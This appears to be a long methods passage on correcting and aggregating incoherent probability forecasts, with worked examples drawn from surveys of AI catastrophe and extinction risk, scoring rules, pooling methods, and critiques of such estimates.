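Researchers can correct incoherent forecasts by finding the coherent set of answers closest to the original ones. This helps when they can't ask people to resolve their conflicting answers because the survey closed years ago, or when asking thousands of forecasters would take too long. Osherson, Lane and colleagues tried this method in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* with college students' estimates of the chances of weather events. Every student's estimates were incoherent but close to a coherent set.

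### The nearest coherent set

Picture a square with the probability of extinction (E) along the bottom and the probability of a global catastrophe (C) up the side. Every pair of answers is a point in this square. The coherent pairs fill a triangle, and its three corners are the three things that can happen:

- No catastrophe: E is 0 and C is 0.
- A catastrophe with survivors: E is 0 and C is 1.
- Extinction: E is 1 and C is 1.

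A forecast that is certain of the outcome lies at a corner of the triangle. Every other coherent forecast is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights are the probabilities of the outcomes. The six-case forecaster, who gives 3% to E and 8% to C, puts 92% on no catastrophe, 5% on a catastrophe without extinction, and 3% on extinction. The square's fourth corner represents extinction without a catastrophe, which is impossible, so forecasts in that half of the square, where E is given a higher probability than C, are incoherent. The forecast of 10% for E and 8% for C lies just outside the triangle, and the nearest coherent forecast is 9% for both.

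Each extra question adds a dimension. Adding loss of control (D) turns the square into a cube, and the coherent forecasts fill a solid whose corners are six of the cube's eight, one for each case. The solid is convex because any weighted average of two coherent forecasts is also coherent.

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed what researchers now call the coherent approximation principle: choose the coherent answers that minimize the sum of the squared changes. They designed it for panels whose members answer different questions, where plain averaging can fail even if everyone is coherent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with two events, p and q:

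- Alice gives p 75% and q 20%.
- Bob gives p 60% and "p and q" 40%.
- Chris gives q 0% and "p and q" 0%.

The averages are 67.5% for p, 10% for q and 20% for "p and q", which is incoherent because "p and q" cannot be more likely than q. Applying the principle keeps p at 67.5% and changes the other two to 15%. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) later develops this into a method that lets experts skip questions, as the Delphi experts did when they rated only the AI risks they knew about.

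Finding the exact correction can take impossibly long. One data set in the *Scalable Algorithms* paper involves 30 basic events, which can combine in over a billion ways. Predd and colleagues therefore correct a few answers at a time. They make the probabilities of p, q and "p and q" coherent with one another, move on to the next small group, and repeat the cycle until the numbers settle. Their program handled 1,598 forecasts from 47 people in about ten seconds, while Osherson and Vardi's took hours. As with checks on small groups, the corrected forecasts may still be incoherent as a whole.

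### Why the corrected answers score better

A scoring rule penalizes a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty if they report what they believe. Someone who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for answering 60% and 0.2425 for answering 65%. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the square, the same person would expect 0.48 for the honest answer of 60% and 0.47 for the exaggerated answer of 65%.

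*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that under any proper scoring rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower total penalty whatever happens. It also proves that no forecast has this advantage over a coherent one. The table shows the Brier penalties for the forecaster who gave 10% to E and 8% to C.

| What happens | Original (10%, 8%) | Corrected (9%, 9%) | Improvement |
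|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1.6564 | 1.6562 | 0.0002 |
| Catastrophe with survivors | 0.8564 | 0.8362 | 0.0202 |
| No catastrophe | 0.0164 | 0.0162 | 0.0002 |

The proof is easiest to see in the square, where the Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for what actually happened. The correction moves the incoherent forecast in a straight line to the nearest coherent point. The whole triangle must lie on or beyond the line through that point at right angles to the move, since otherwise another coherent point would be nearer. Each of the triangle's corners is therefore closer to the corrected forecast than to the original. By Pythagoras's theorem, the penalty falls by at least the squared length of the move, here 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. The same argument works for other proper rules, with a measure called a Bregman divergence replacing squared distance.

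Replacing an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent one always improves the score, but the gain can be tiny, and other coherent forecasts can also guarantee an improvement. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone gives 95% to an event and 55% to a broader event that contains it. The nearest coherent answers are 75% for both. Answers of 60% and 90% also beat the original in every case, and they beat the nearest answers if only the broader event happens (a total squared error of 0.37 against 0.625). The theorem therefore doesn't show which coherent forecast to adopt.

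*Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes how the link between coherence and proper scoring extends to conditional answers, with a penalty that applies only if the condition comes true. But the coherent answers now form a curved surface, so the argument with the wall no longer works. For the forecaster who gives 8% to C, 3% to E and 60% to "E given C", the nearest coherent answers are about 7.2%, 4.3% and 59.9%. These score worse than the original answers if a catastrophe leaves survivors. Answers of 7.3%, 4.3% and 58.7% would score better than the original in every case.

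Both corrections also barely change the conditional answer of 60%, because a smaller change to C or E is enough to remove the conflict. But the forecaster may have been sure of C and E and guessed the 60%.

### When the probabilities are tiny

Suppose a survey respondent gives extinction a probability of 1% and the wider catastrophe 0.01%. Minimizing the squared changes moves both answers to 0.505%, or about 1 in 200. Another option is to minimize the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, described in the section on conditional trees, with the correction as the new forecast and the original answer as the old one. This divergence matches the logarithmic scoring rule. Hess and Levine show that minimizing it reconciles two answers about the same event by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9,999, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 995, so both answers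 move to about 0.10%.

The two results differ by a factor of five. Squared distance halves the respondent's probability of extinction and multiplies their probability of catastrophe by 50, because it penalizes a change of half a percentage point equally at any starting probability. KL divergence divides the probability of extinction by ten and multiplies the probability of catastrophe by ten. This suits a respondent who considered the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 before choosing 0.01%. KL divergence is risky if the respondent chose 0.01% carelessly, and an answer of exactly zero for catastrophe would force the probability of extinction to zero as well.

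Hess and Levine also consider KL divergence with the old and new forecasts swapped, which again gives 0.505%. This is the right choice if each answer is a frequency from a separate sample of equal size. Nobody imagines 10,000 futures for each question, but a person who did, and found 100 extinctions in one batch and one catastrophe in the other, should pool the batches and answer 101 in 20,000.

Asking the respondent could produce something quite different from either correction.

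| | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1% | 0.01% |
| Correction by squared distance | 0.505% | 0.505% |
| Correction by KL divergence | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| "I put the numbers in the wrong boxes" | 0.01% | 1% |
| "I thought catastrophe meant that some people survive" | 1% | 1.01% |
| "I typed 0.01 because I meant 1 in 100" | 1% | 1% |

Both corrections give AI catastrophe and extinction the same probability, which implies that no AI catastrophe would leave survivors, and few people believe that. The probabilities come out equal because the nearest coherent point is always on the edge of the triangle where they match. If the respondent entered the two probabilities in the wrong boxes, even the KL correction makes extinction ten times too likely.

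If respondents misread "catastrophe", their beliefs were coherent and the question's wording caused the inconsistency. Correcting their answers would then lower a sound estimate of the probability of extinction and remove the only sign that the wording had confused someone. Researchers who correct answers should also publish the originals and look for inconsistencies that many respondents share.

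KL divergence doesn't always give the lower risk. In the noise model from the section on wording, the six-case forecaster misreads 5% of imagined cases, and their average answers to the six cases add to 120%. The next table shows three ways to reduce the total to 100%.

| | Extinction | Any of the five harms |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying belief | 3% | 12% |
| Average answers, added up | 12.7% | 35.8% |
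| Squared distance (subtract 3.3 points from each case) | 6.0% | 19.1% |
| KL divergence (multiply all the odds by 0.63) | 8.1% | 23.1% |
| Dividing every answer by 1.2 | 10.6% | 29.8% |

All three totals are coherent, but each leaves extinction at least twice as likely as the forecaster really thinks. The noise pushed every small probability upwards, and a method that looks only for the smallest change can't account for that. The choice of distance also depends on how the researcher plans to average people's forecasts. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains that each distance pairs naturally with a different kind of average.

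### Whether correction improves accuracy

Since correction by squared distance is certain to improve the Brier score, a better Brier score is weak evidence that it works. Predd and colleagues also measured what they call slope, which is the average probability people gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that didn't. The theorem doesn't cover slope. The researchers corrected each person's answers separately in five older data sets from Houston, with 17 to 47 people in each.

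| Subject | Brier before | Brier after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.153 | 0.172 |
| Basketball game 1 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.140 | 0.186 |
| Basketball game 2 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| House prices and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.129 | 0.210 |

Correction raised the slope every time, so it helped to separate events that happened from those that didn't. But on stocks, and on house prices and pollution, the forecasters' Brier scores both before and after correction were worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

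*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) compared asking people for probabilities directly with asking them how much more likely one event is than another. Correcting for incoherence improved accuracy in every case, both for forecasts and for events with known probabilities.

Some of the gain comes from correcting probabilities that add to more than 100%. In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts read about an invented region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They learned how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of twelve traits, such as speaking a certain language. They then gave the probability that a detained man came from each tribe. The correct probabilities, calculated by treating the traits as independent within each tribe, were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The analysts'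 four probabilities added on average to 154% in one half of the group and 177% in the other, although their probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" added to nearly 100%.

Making the four answers add to 100% cut the analysts' average error by about a third, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers reduced it to 9. However, the same correction also cut the error of randomly generated answers by about a third, from 33 points to 21. Most of the benefit to the analysts could therefore have come from removing the excess over 100%, which helps any set of inflated numbers and adds no information about which tribe was likelier.

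### Giving coherent people more weight

A group forecast can also use coherence to decide whom to trust. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compare several formulas for this, including

weight = e^(−β × distance)

where the distance is how far a person's answers are from coherence, and a larger β penalizes incoherence more heavily. With β at zero, everyone counts equally.

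The largest test, in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011), used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Giving more credible people more weight in the correction made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than correction without weights. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports two smaller studies in which correcting people's answers and then weighting them improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

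Karvetski's team asked 58 students about 60 general-knowledge topics. The students gave a probability for each of four related statements per topic. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Some students saw each topic's four statements in a row. Others answered one statement from every topic before moving on to a second statement from each.

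Collins and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers even an hour apart, while someone who is guessing will probably forget the earlier guess and contradict it. When the statements appear together, guessers can make their numbers add up, so coherence no longer distinguishes them from people who know the answer. In the best case, weighting cut the average error by 21.4% compared with equal weighting. A questionnaire that warns people about conflicts, as the previous section recommended, would weaken this signal, so the weights should be based on the answers people gave before the warning.

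The team also reanalysed an experiment in which 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from the statistics they were given. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%, but for a different reason. The right answers followed from the probability rules, so people who applied the rules correctly were both coherent and accurate.

Weighting heavily by coherence sometimes reduced accuracy. With the strongest penalty for incoherence in the turtle task, simulated groups of 100 could be less accurate than groups of 25. Four participants had answered 50% to every question, which was perfectly coherent but about 25 points wrong on average. A larger group was more likely to include one of them, and the formula then gave that person a lot of influence. People can also be coherent while being confidently wrong. Among the British analysts, weighting by coherence did slightly worse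 than a plain average.

A person's coherence on one topic is also a limited guide to their accuracy on another. In the general-knowledge data, weighting people by the coherence of their answers on the other topics helped little, and it did not reliably help when the related statements had appeared together. Fan and colleagues likewise found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

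The method worked for two reasons, and neither applies to AI catastrophe. Nobody knows whether humanity will survive until 2100, so we can't use consistent answers to identify people who do. The probability rules also don't determine the answer here, although they did for the turtles.

The formula also barely penalizes conflicts between small numbers. With β at 10, the respondent who gave extinction 1% and catastrophe 0.01% would keep 93% of their weight, even though extinction is a type of catastrophe and they rated it a hundred times as likely. Someone who gave 50% to an event and 53% to its opposite would keep only 81%. Researchers could switch to a distance measure based on odds, but none of these experiments tested weighting or correction on rare events a century away. They used elections, stocks, basketball, trivia and puzzles with known answers.

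### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

A coherent forecast may still lack a sound basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that this is true of all estimates of extinction risk from AI. Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. They can also use a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

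They point to the 2022 tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. They don't object to such forecasts as research, but they are concerned about governments using them, because governments owe an explanation to the people a policy harms, such as companies that would otherwise benefit from openly released AI models.

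Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary track records can't reveal whether someone exaggerates tiny risks, so a good record can't make up for a missing explanation as it normally would. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

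Those totals apply only if the two people forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Testing people on rare events is therefore less hopeless than the essay suggests. It would still take years, though, and someone who is good at forecasting coups or dam failures may not be good at forecasting AI.

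Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk, therefore missed their main point when it dismissed their essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief. A commenter on the essay made the better objection that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a political view, and a reader who worries more about irreversible harm could place the burden elsewhere. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to a later essay by the same pair, rejects putting "speculative" risks in a category of their own and giving them low priority.

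Defenders of forecasting also reply that people who avoid numbers still make estimates. A government that calls a risk "negligible" has estimated it, using a word that readers will interpret differently. Probabilities can also track a changing situation that has no obvious precedent. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, and their forecast reached 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion began. However, the question about extinction won't be settled within weeks, as the Ukraine question was.

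The difference between 1% and 0.01% is large in a cost-benefit analysis, although Narayanan and Kapoor question whether it matters which one policymakers believe, since both sound low. With eight billion people alive, 1% is an expected loss of 80 million lives and 0.01% is 800,000. For the respondent who gave those two numbers, the two ways of correcting them imply expected losses of 40 million and 8 million. An analyst who published only one of these corrected figures would hide the fact that the choice of formula changes the estimate fivefold, which is the kind of false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

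Checking forecasts for coherence can show what a person's other opinions commit them to, though it can't supply the missing evidence. In an example from one defence of these forecasts, a skeptic puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1 in a million. The skeptic also sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000 if that happened. The last two numbers imply an extinction probability of at least 1% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the skeptic's overall figure, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

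Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on the labour market, because forecasters can build up a track record on them. A track record on cyberattacks could test the skeptic's 1% in the same way, but not the 1 in 1,000, which is still a judgement about extinction.

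## Combining forecasts from many people

Group figures such as medians can contradict one another even if every respondent was coherent. Whether they do depends on how the researcher combines the answers.

### What averaging does to related outcomes

Suppose three people divide 100% among extinction, a catastrophe with survivors, and neither. The last three rows of the table combine their answers.

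| | Extinction | Other catastrophe | Neither | Some catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Second person | 0% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Third person | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Linear pool | 6.7% | 6.7% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Geometric pool | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Two of the three people see a 20% chance of catastrophe, but one assigns all of it to the first kind and the other to the second. The third person gives both kinds 0%. The median for each kind is therefore 0%, while the median for "some catastrophe" is 20%. The medians for the first kind, the second kind and no catastrophe add up to only 80%.

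Medians preserve some of the rules of probability. An outcome never gets a higher median than a broader outcome that includes it, and the medians for an event and its opposite add to 100%. For forecasts of dates, taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. Adamczewski used medians to combine the AI Impacts timelines for this reason, though with very low confidence that they improve on means.

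A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of people's probabilities. It preserves every rule that involves only adding and subtracting, so a pool of coherent forecasts is guaranteed to be coherent only if each person's weight stays the same across questions. Suppose one expert gives 10% to extinction and 12% to catastrophe, and another gives 1% and 2%. A researcher who gives all the weight to the first expert on extinction and to the second on catastrophe will publish 10% for extinction and 2% for catastrophe, which is impossible because extinction is a kind of catastrophe.

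A geometric pool multiplies people's probabilities for each case and takes a root. The results usually add to less than 100%, so the last step is to rescale them. For two people who give a case the probabilities p and q, and who have equal weight,

pooled probability = √(p × q) / (the sum of √(p × q) over all the cases)

For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds, as *Aggregating forecasts* notes. If either person gives an outcome a probability of zero, its pooled probability is also zero, which is why the geometric pool in the table gives "no catastrophe" a probability of 1.

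The rescaling also makes the result depend on how the researcher grouped the outcomes. Suppose Nina gives 1% to extinction, 9% to other catastrophes and 90% to neither, while Omar gives 9%, 1% and 90%. Both put the chance of some catastrophe at 10%. The geometric means of their answers are 3%, 3% and 90%, which add to 96%. After rescaling, each kind of catastrophe gets 3.125%, so the chance of some catastrophe is 6.25%. If the researcher had offered only "catastrophe" and "neither", the pooled chance of catastrophe would have been 10%.

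Splitting the harmful cases while leaving "neither" whole lowers the geometric pool's probability of harm whenever people disagree about how the harm divides, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Pooling each yes-or-no question separately doesn't solve the problem, because the results can be incoherent. Nina and Omar would then have about 3.1% for extinction, 3.1% for other catastrophes and 10% for either, although the first two should add up to the third.

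### Rare risks

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against geometric averaging with an example in which one expert puts an event at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. If you think each expert has an even chance of being right, the law of total probability gives 5.5%, so that is the probability you should use when betting.

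Supporters of the geometric mean reply that the arithmetic mean barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. In Adamczewski's example, two experts give 10% and 1%. If the second expert lowers the 1% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

They also point out that the geometric mean handles new evidence consistently. Suppose both experts learn of an AI incident that they consider ten times as likely if the event is coming than if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, so the geometric mean of the odds also rises tenfold. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether updating or averaging comes first. Updating the two forecasts and then averaging gives 30.9%, while updating the average of 5.5% gives 36.8%.

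A critic can answer that the weights should have changed too. The expert who said 10% had thought the incident more likely, so that expert deserves more trust once it happens. Adjusting the weights for how well each expert predicted the incident raises the first figure to exactly 36.8%. On this view, the geometric mean gets the update right only by ignoring the evidence about the experts.

*Aggregating forecasts* cites empirical tests by Satopää and colleagues that support the geometric mean of odds. Such tests need questions with known answers, so they can't establish which average is better for forecasts of extinction by 2100, which differ by factors of thousands. When forecasts differ that much, one dissenting forecaster can dominate either average.

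| Ten forecasters | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nine say 0.001%, one says 10% | 1.0% | 0.0025% |
| Nine say 10%, one says 1 in a billion | 9.0% | 1.7% |

In the first row, one worried person raises the arithmetic mean of the group's risk estimates a thousandfold. In the second, one person who is confident of safety lowers the geometric mean by more than four-fifths.

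Zeros are an extreme case of this. Adamczewski couldn't apply the geometric mean of odds directly to the AI Impacts timelines, because for nearly every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Analysts can replace extreme answers with a chosen limit, but he calls this "a highly subjective choice that massively affects the results". Suppose four people say 10% and one says 0%. If the analyst raises the zero to 1%, the geometric mean of odds gives 6.4%. Raising it to 0.01% gives 2.7%, and raising it to 1 in a million gives 1.1%. The arithmetic mean stays between 8.0% and 8.2%. Seven of the 163 forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction a probability of zero, so the geometric mean of odds for the whole group would depend partly on the number the analyst chose to replace those zeros.

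The arithmetic mean is the better default for AI risk surveys. It keeps the probabilities of related outcomes consistent and doesn't require replacing zeros with made-up numbers. It also gives the average of the respondents' expected losses, which a cost-benefit analysis needs. The geometric pool is also worth reporting, because a large gap between the two shows that a few answers strongly affect the result.

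Neither average combines the forecasters' evidence. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two experts find independent pieces of evidence, each of which alone lowers it to 10%. Someone with both pieces should put it at about 1.2%, but both averages stay at 10%. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) explains that the ideal is to combine the information behind the forecasts, and that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is generally not well calibrated. People who forecast AI catastrophe mostly share the same evidence, so letting them exchange reasons before they give final answers is safer than pushing their average further from 50%.

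### Averaging conditional probabilities

Conditional probabilities need more care because people can disagree about the condition as well as the outcome. For example, the condition might be that someone builds AI capable of taking over, and the outcome that the AI takes over.

| | Condition | Outcome if the condition holds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Second person | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
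| Average | 45% | 25.5% | 20.05% |

Multiplying the first two averages gives 11.5%, not 20.05%, because the first person gave higher answers on both steps. When high answers go together like this, the average of the products exceeds the product of the averages. Both figures are possible probabilities, but only 20.05% is the average of the two people's probabilities of a takeover.

To stay coherent, the pooled conditional probability has to be the pooled probability of both things, divided by the pooled probability of the condition:

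20.05% / 45% = 44.6%

This is a weighted average of the 50% and the 1%, with weights in proportion to 80% and 10%. The first person therefore counts eight times as much as the second:

8/9 × 50% + 1/9 × 1% = 44.6%

People who think the condition likely get more weight because the conditional probability describes what the group should believe on learning that the condition has come true. If you had started out giving the first and second person an even chance of being right, you would then trust the first eight times as much, because the first gave the condition eight times the probability that the second did.

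A geometric pool gives their conditional answers equal weight. Applied to the three cases (both the condition and the outcome, the condition alone, and neither), it gives a 9.1% probability of the outcome if the condition holds and a 3.1% probability of both. The overall risk therefore differs by more than a factor of six between the two pools.

A researcher might still want to give the second person more weight on the second step, perhaps because they study AI control professionally. That is legitimate, but the result combines different people's expertise on different steps. The researcher should say so and not present it as the group's average forecast.

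Medians create a similar problem when readers divide one by another. Suppose three people give these probabilities:

| | Extinction | Catastrophe | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| Second person | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Third person | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 50% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 20%, while the median of the three shares is 50%. The 20% combines the second person's extinction forecast with the third person's catastrophe forecast, so it needn't resemble anyone's view. The 50% is the middle person's estimate of the chance that a catastrophe becomes an extinction. Dividing the means gives 37.5%, which is the linear pool's conditional probability. Researchers can report either of the last two figures if they explain which one they chose.

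### Sampling a chain across respondents

The same issues matter more in a long chain. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay first posted under the name Froolow, the health economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums that often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The respondents gave probabilities for six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's premises, that lead from the invention of artificial general intelligence to a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls.

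Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no signs of alien civilizations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were at least 50%.

The headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the products' odds. Taking the geometric mean of the odds at each step first, then multiplying the resulting probabilities, had given 18.7%. Bates explained that the results differ because high and low answers don't cancel in a chain. An answer of 10% on one step cuts the product to a tenth, and even an answer of 100% on the next can't restore it. Bates was among the winners of Open Philanthropy's competition for ideas that could change its views on AI (*AI Worldviews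 Contest Winners*, 2023).

The main objection to sampling each step separately is that it mixes the views of people who disagree about AI in general. In one reader's example, Aida gives each of six steps a 10% probability and Bjorn gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives 1 in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, which average to 47%. Independent sampling mostly produces chains in which Aida is right about some steps and Bjorn about others, and the average falls to 2.6%. But someone who learns that Aida was wrong about the first three steps should start to doubt her on the fourth.

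Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against the method, but replied that the survey answers were only weakly correlated, and that the correlation was mostly among steps related to alignment. A shorter chain of four steps gave similar results. When another reader suggested keeping each respondent's six answers together, Bates calculated the figures in the bottom row of the table below.

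| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step sampled separately | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Bates thought the difference between 1.6% and 2.3% was too small to invalidate the approach. But the arithmetic mean nearly doubles, from 9.65% to 17.3%, so the correlations matter a good deal with that average. Still, most of the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean divides the risk by six or more in either row, while sampling the steps separately divides it by less than two.

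The arithmetic mean in the top row doesn't need a simulation. If the steps are independent, the average product equals the product of the average answers. Bates calculated this as 9.74% in reply to a reader. Gaps in the survey data explain the small difference between that figure and the one in the top row.

The 1.6% is also too low if each simulated product is, as Bates describes it, a world we might live in with its own level of risk. The overall probability is then the arithmetic mean of those risks, by the law of total probability. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean by themselves.

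Bates replied that any single average is misleading and that the spread matters more. If some houses have faulty wiring and a 50% yearly risk of fire while the rest have a 1% risk, an owner should find out who wired the house before buying insurance for an average risk. This is good advice when there is a fact to discover, but the survey doesn't show that such a fact explains the spread of answers. A respondent who says 50% might think the outcome truly depends on chance, or might be unsure whether the problem is nearly hopeless or nearly trivial, and the simulation treats both answers the same way.

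The result is also sensitive to a few low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates had also changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, because 0% and 100% can't be converted into usable odds. As Bates noted, this treated an answer of 99.9% as more certain than an answer of 100%.

### Correcting before or after averaging

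If some respondents give incoherent probabilities, a researcher can make each person's answers coherent and then average them, or average first and make the result coherent. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew works out when the order matters.

Pettigrew's example has two influenza experts. Amira gives 50% to a pandemic in 2019 and 10% to no pandemic, while Benito gives 20% and 60%. Their answers total 60% and 80% instead of 100%, so both experts are incoherent. Moving each expert to the nearest coherent answers by squared distance adds the same amount to both of that expert's answers, which gives Amira 70% and 30% and Benito 30% and 70%. Using Pettigrew's version of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead multiplies both of an expert's answers by the same factor, which gives Amira 83% and 17% and Benito 25% and 75%.

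The table shows the final probability of a pandemic when Amira has 40% of the weight and Benito has 60%.

| Average | Correction | Correct first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Squared distance | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Arithmetic | KL divergence | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Geometric | KL divergence | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Geometric | Squared distance | 45.8% | 49.6% |

The order of averaging and correcting makes no difference when arithmetic averaging is paired with squared distance, or geometric averaging with KL divergence. Pettigrew proves that this holds for any partition, and that a one-step method, which finds the coherent forecast closest on average to everyone's answers, gives the same results. Within a large family of distance measures, these are the only two that work this way with these averages. The geometric result requires measuring from the corrected answers to the original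 ones. If the researcher measures in the other direction, no measure in the family works with geometric averaging.

Pettigrew calls his results "philosophical booster rockets" because they can extend an existing argument for one of the averages or distances but can't provide the initial argument. For example, if a researcher has chosen the linear pool for other reasons, the results give them a reason to correct incoherent forecasts using squared distance.

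The order of correcting and averaging can matter when probabilities are small, because subtracting the same amount from each answer can push one below zero. Suppose an expert gives 1% to extinction, 14% to other catastrophes and 100% to neither, for a total of 115%. Subtracting 5 points from each would leave extinction at −4%, so the nearest coherent forecast is 0%, 7% and 93%. Suppose a second expert gives 10%, 10% and 80%. Correcting first and then averaging puts extinction at 5%, while averaging first and then correcting puts it at 3%. For AI extinction, researchers should therefore check whether any corrected probability is zero before assuming that the order doesn't matter.

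### Missing answers and mixed questions

Even a linear pool can become incoherent if people skip questions. Suppose one person gives 10% to extinction and 12% to catastrophe, and another gives 2% to catastrophe and leaves extinction blank. Each person's answers are coherent, but averaging the available answers gives 10% for extinction and only 7% for catastrophe, which includes extinction.

The second person's 2% for catastrophe limits their probability for extinction to between 0% and 2%, so the group's average for extinction must lie between 5% and 6%. Reporting that range is better than dropping the second person or assuming they agreed with the first. If the range is too wide to be useful, the researcher can estimate the missing answer from those of similar respondents, provided the report also gives the range.

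When a survey randomly assigns different versions of a question, the mean answers to each version are comparable, even though the design leaves most answers blank. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 16.2% with no deadline and 14.4% within 100 years. The difference suggests that respondents put about 1.8 percentage points on the period after 100 years, although the group sizes leave a margin of error of roughly two points. Both medians were 5%, so subtracting them would wrongly suggest that nobody saw any later risk. The group means can't show how a particular person divided their risk between the next 100 years and the period after.

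Averaging two forecasts can be reasonable when they describe the same outcome, as the two formats of the AI Impacts timeline questions do, but it is harder to defend when the outcomes differ. Adamczewski also merges the forecasts for automating every task and every occupation. These reached 50% in 2047 and 2116 respectively in the original analysis, and his combined forecast reaches it in 2073. He argues that separate results invite people to quote whichever they prefer, and he found that reports had mostly used the earlier date. He has only moderate confidence in merging them. Readers can't tell from the combined forecast when AI is expected to be able to do every task, so the separate forecasts should appear beside it.

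Respondents can also disagree about definitions without the researcher knowing. Two people who share the six-case forecast could answer 3% and 12% when asked for "p(doom)" because they define the term differently. The average is 7.5%, which neither person assigns to either outcome. Bates's survey had a milder form of this problem, since some respondents understood "alignment" differently and some assumed that no other existential risk would strike first.

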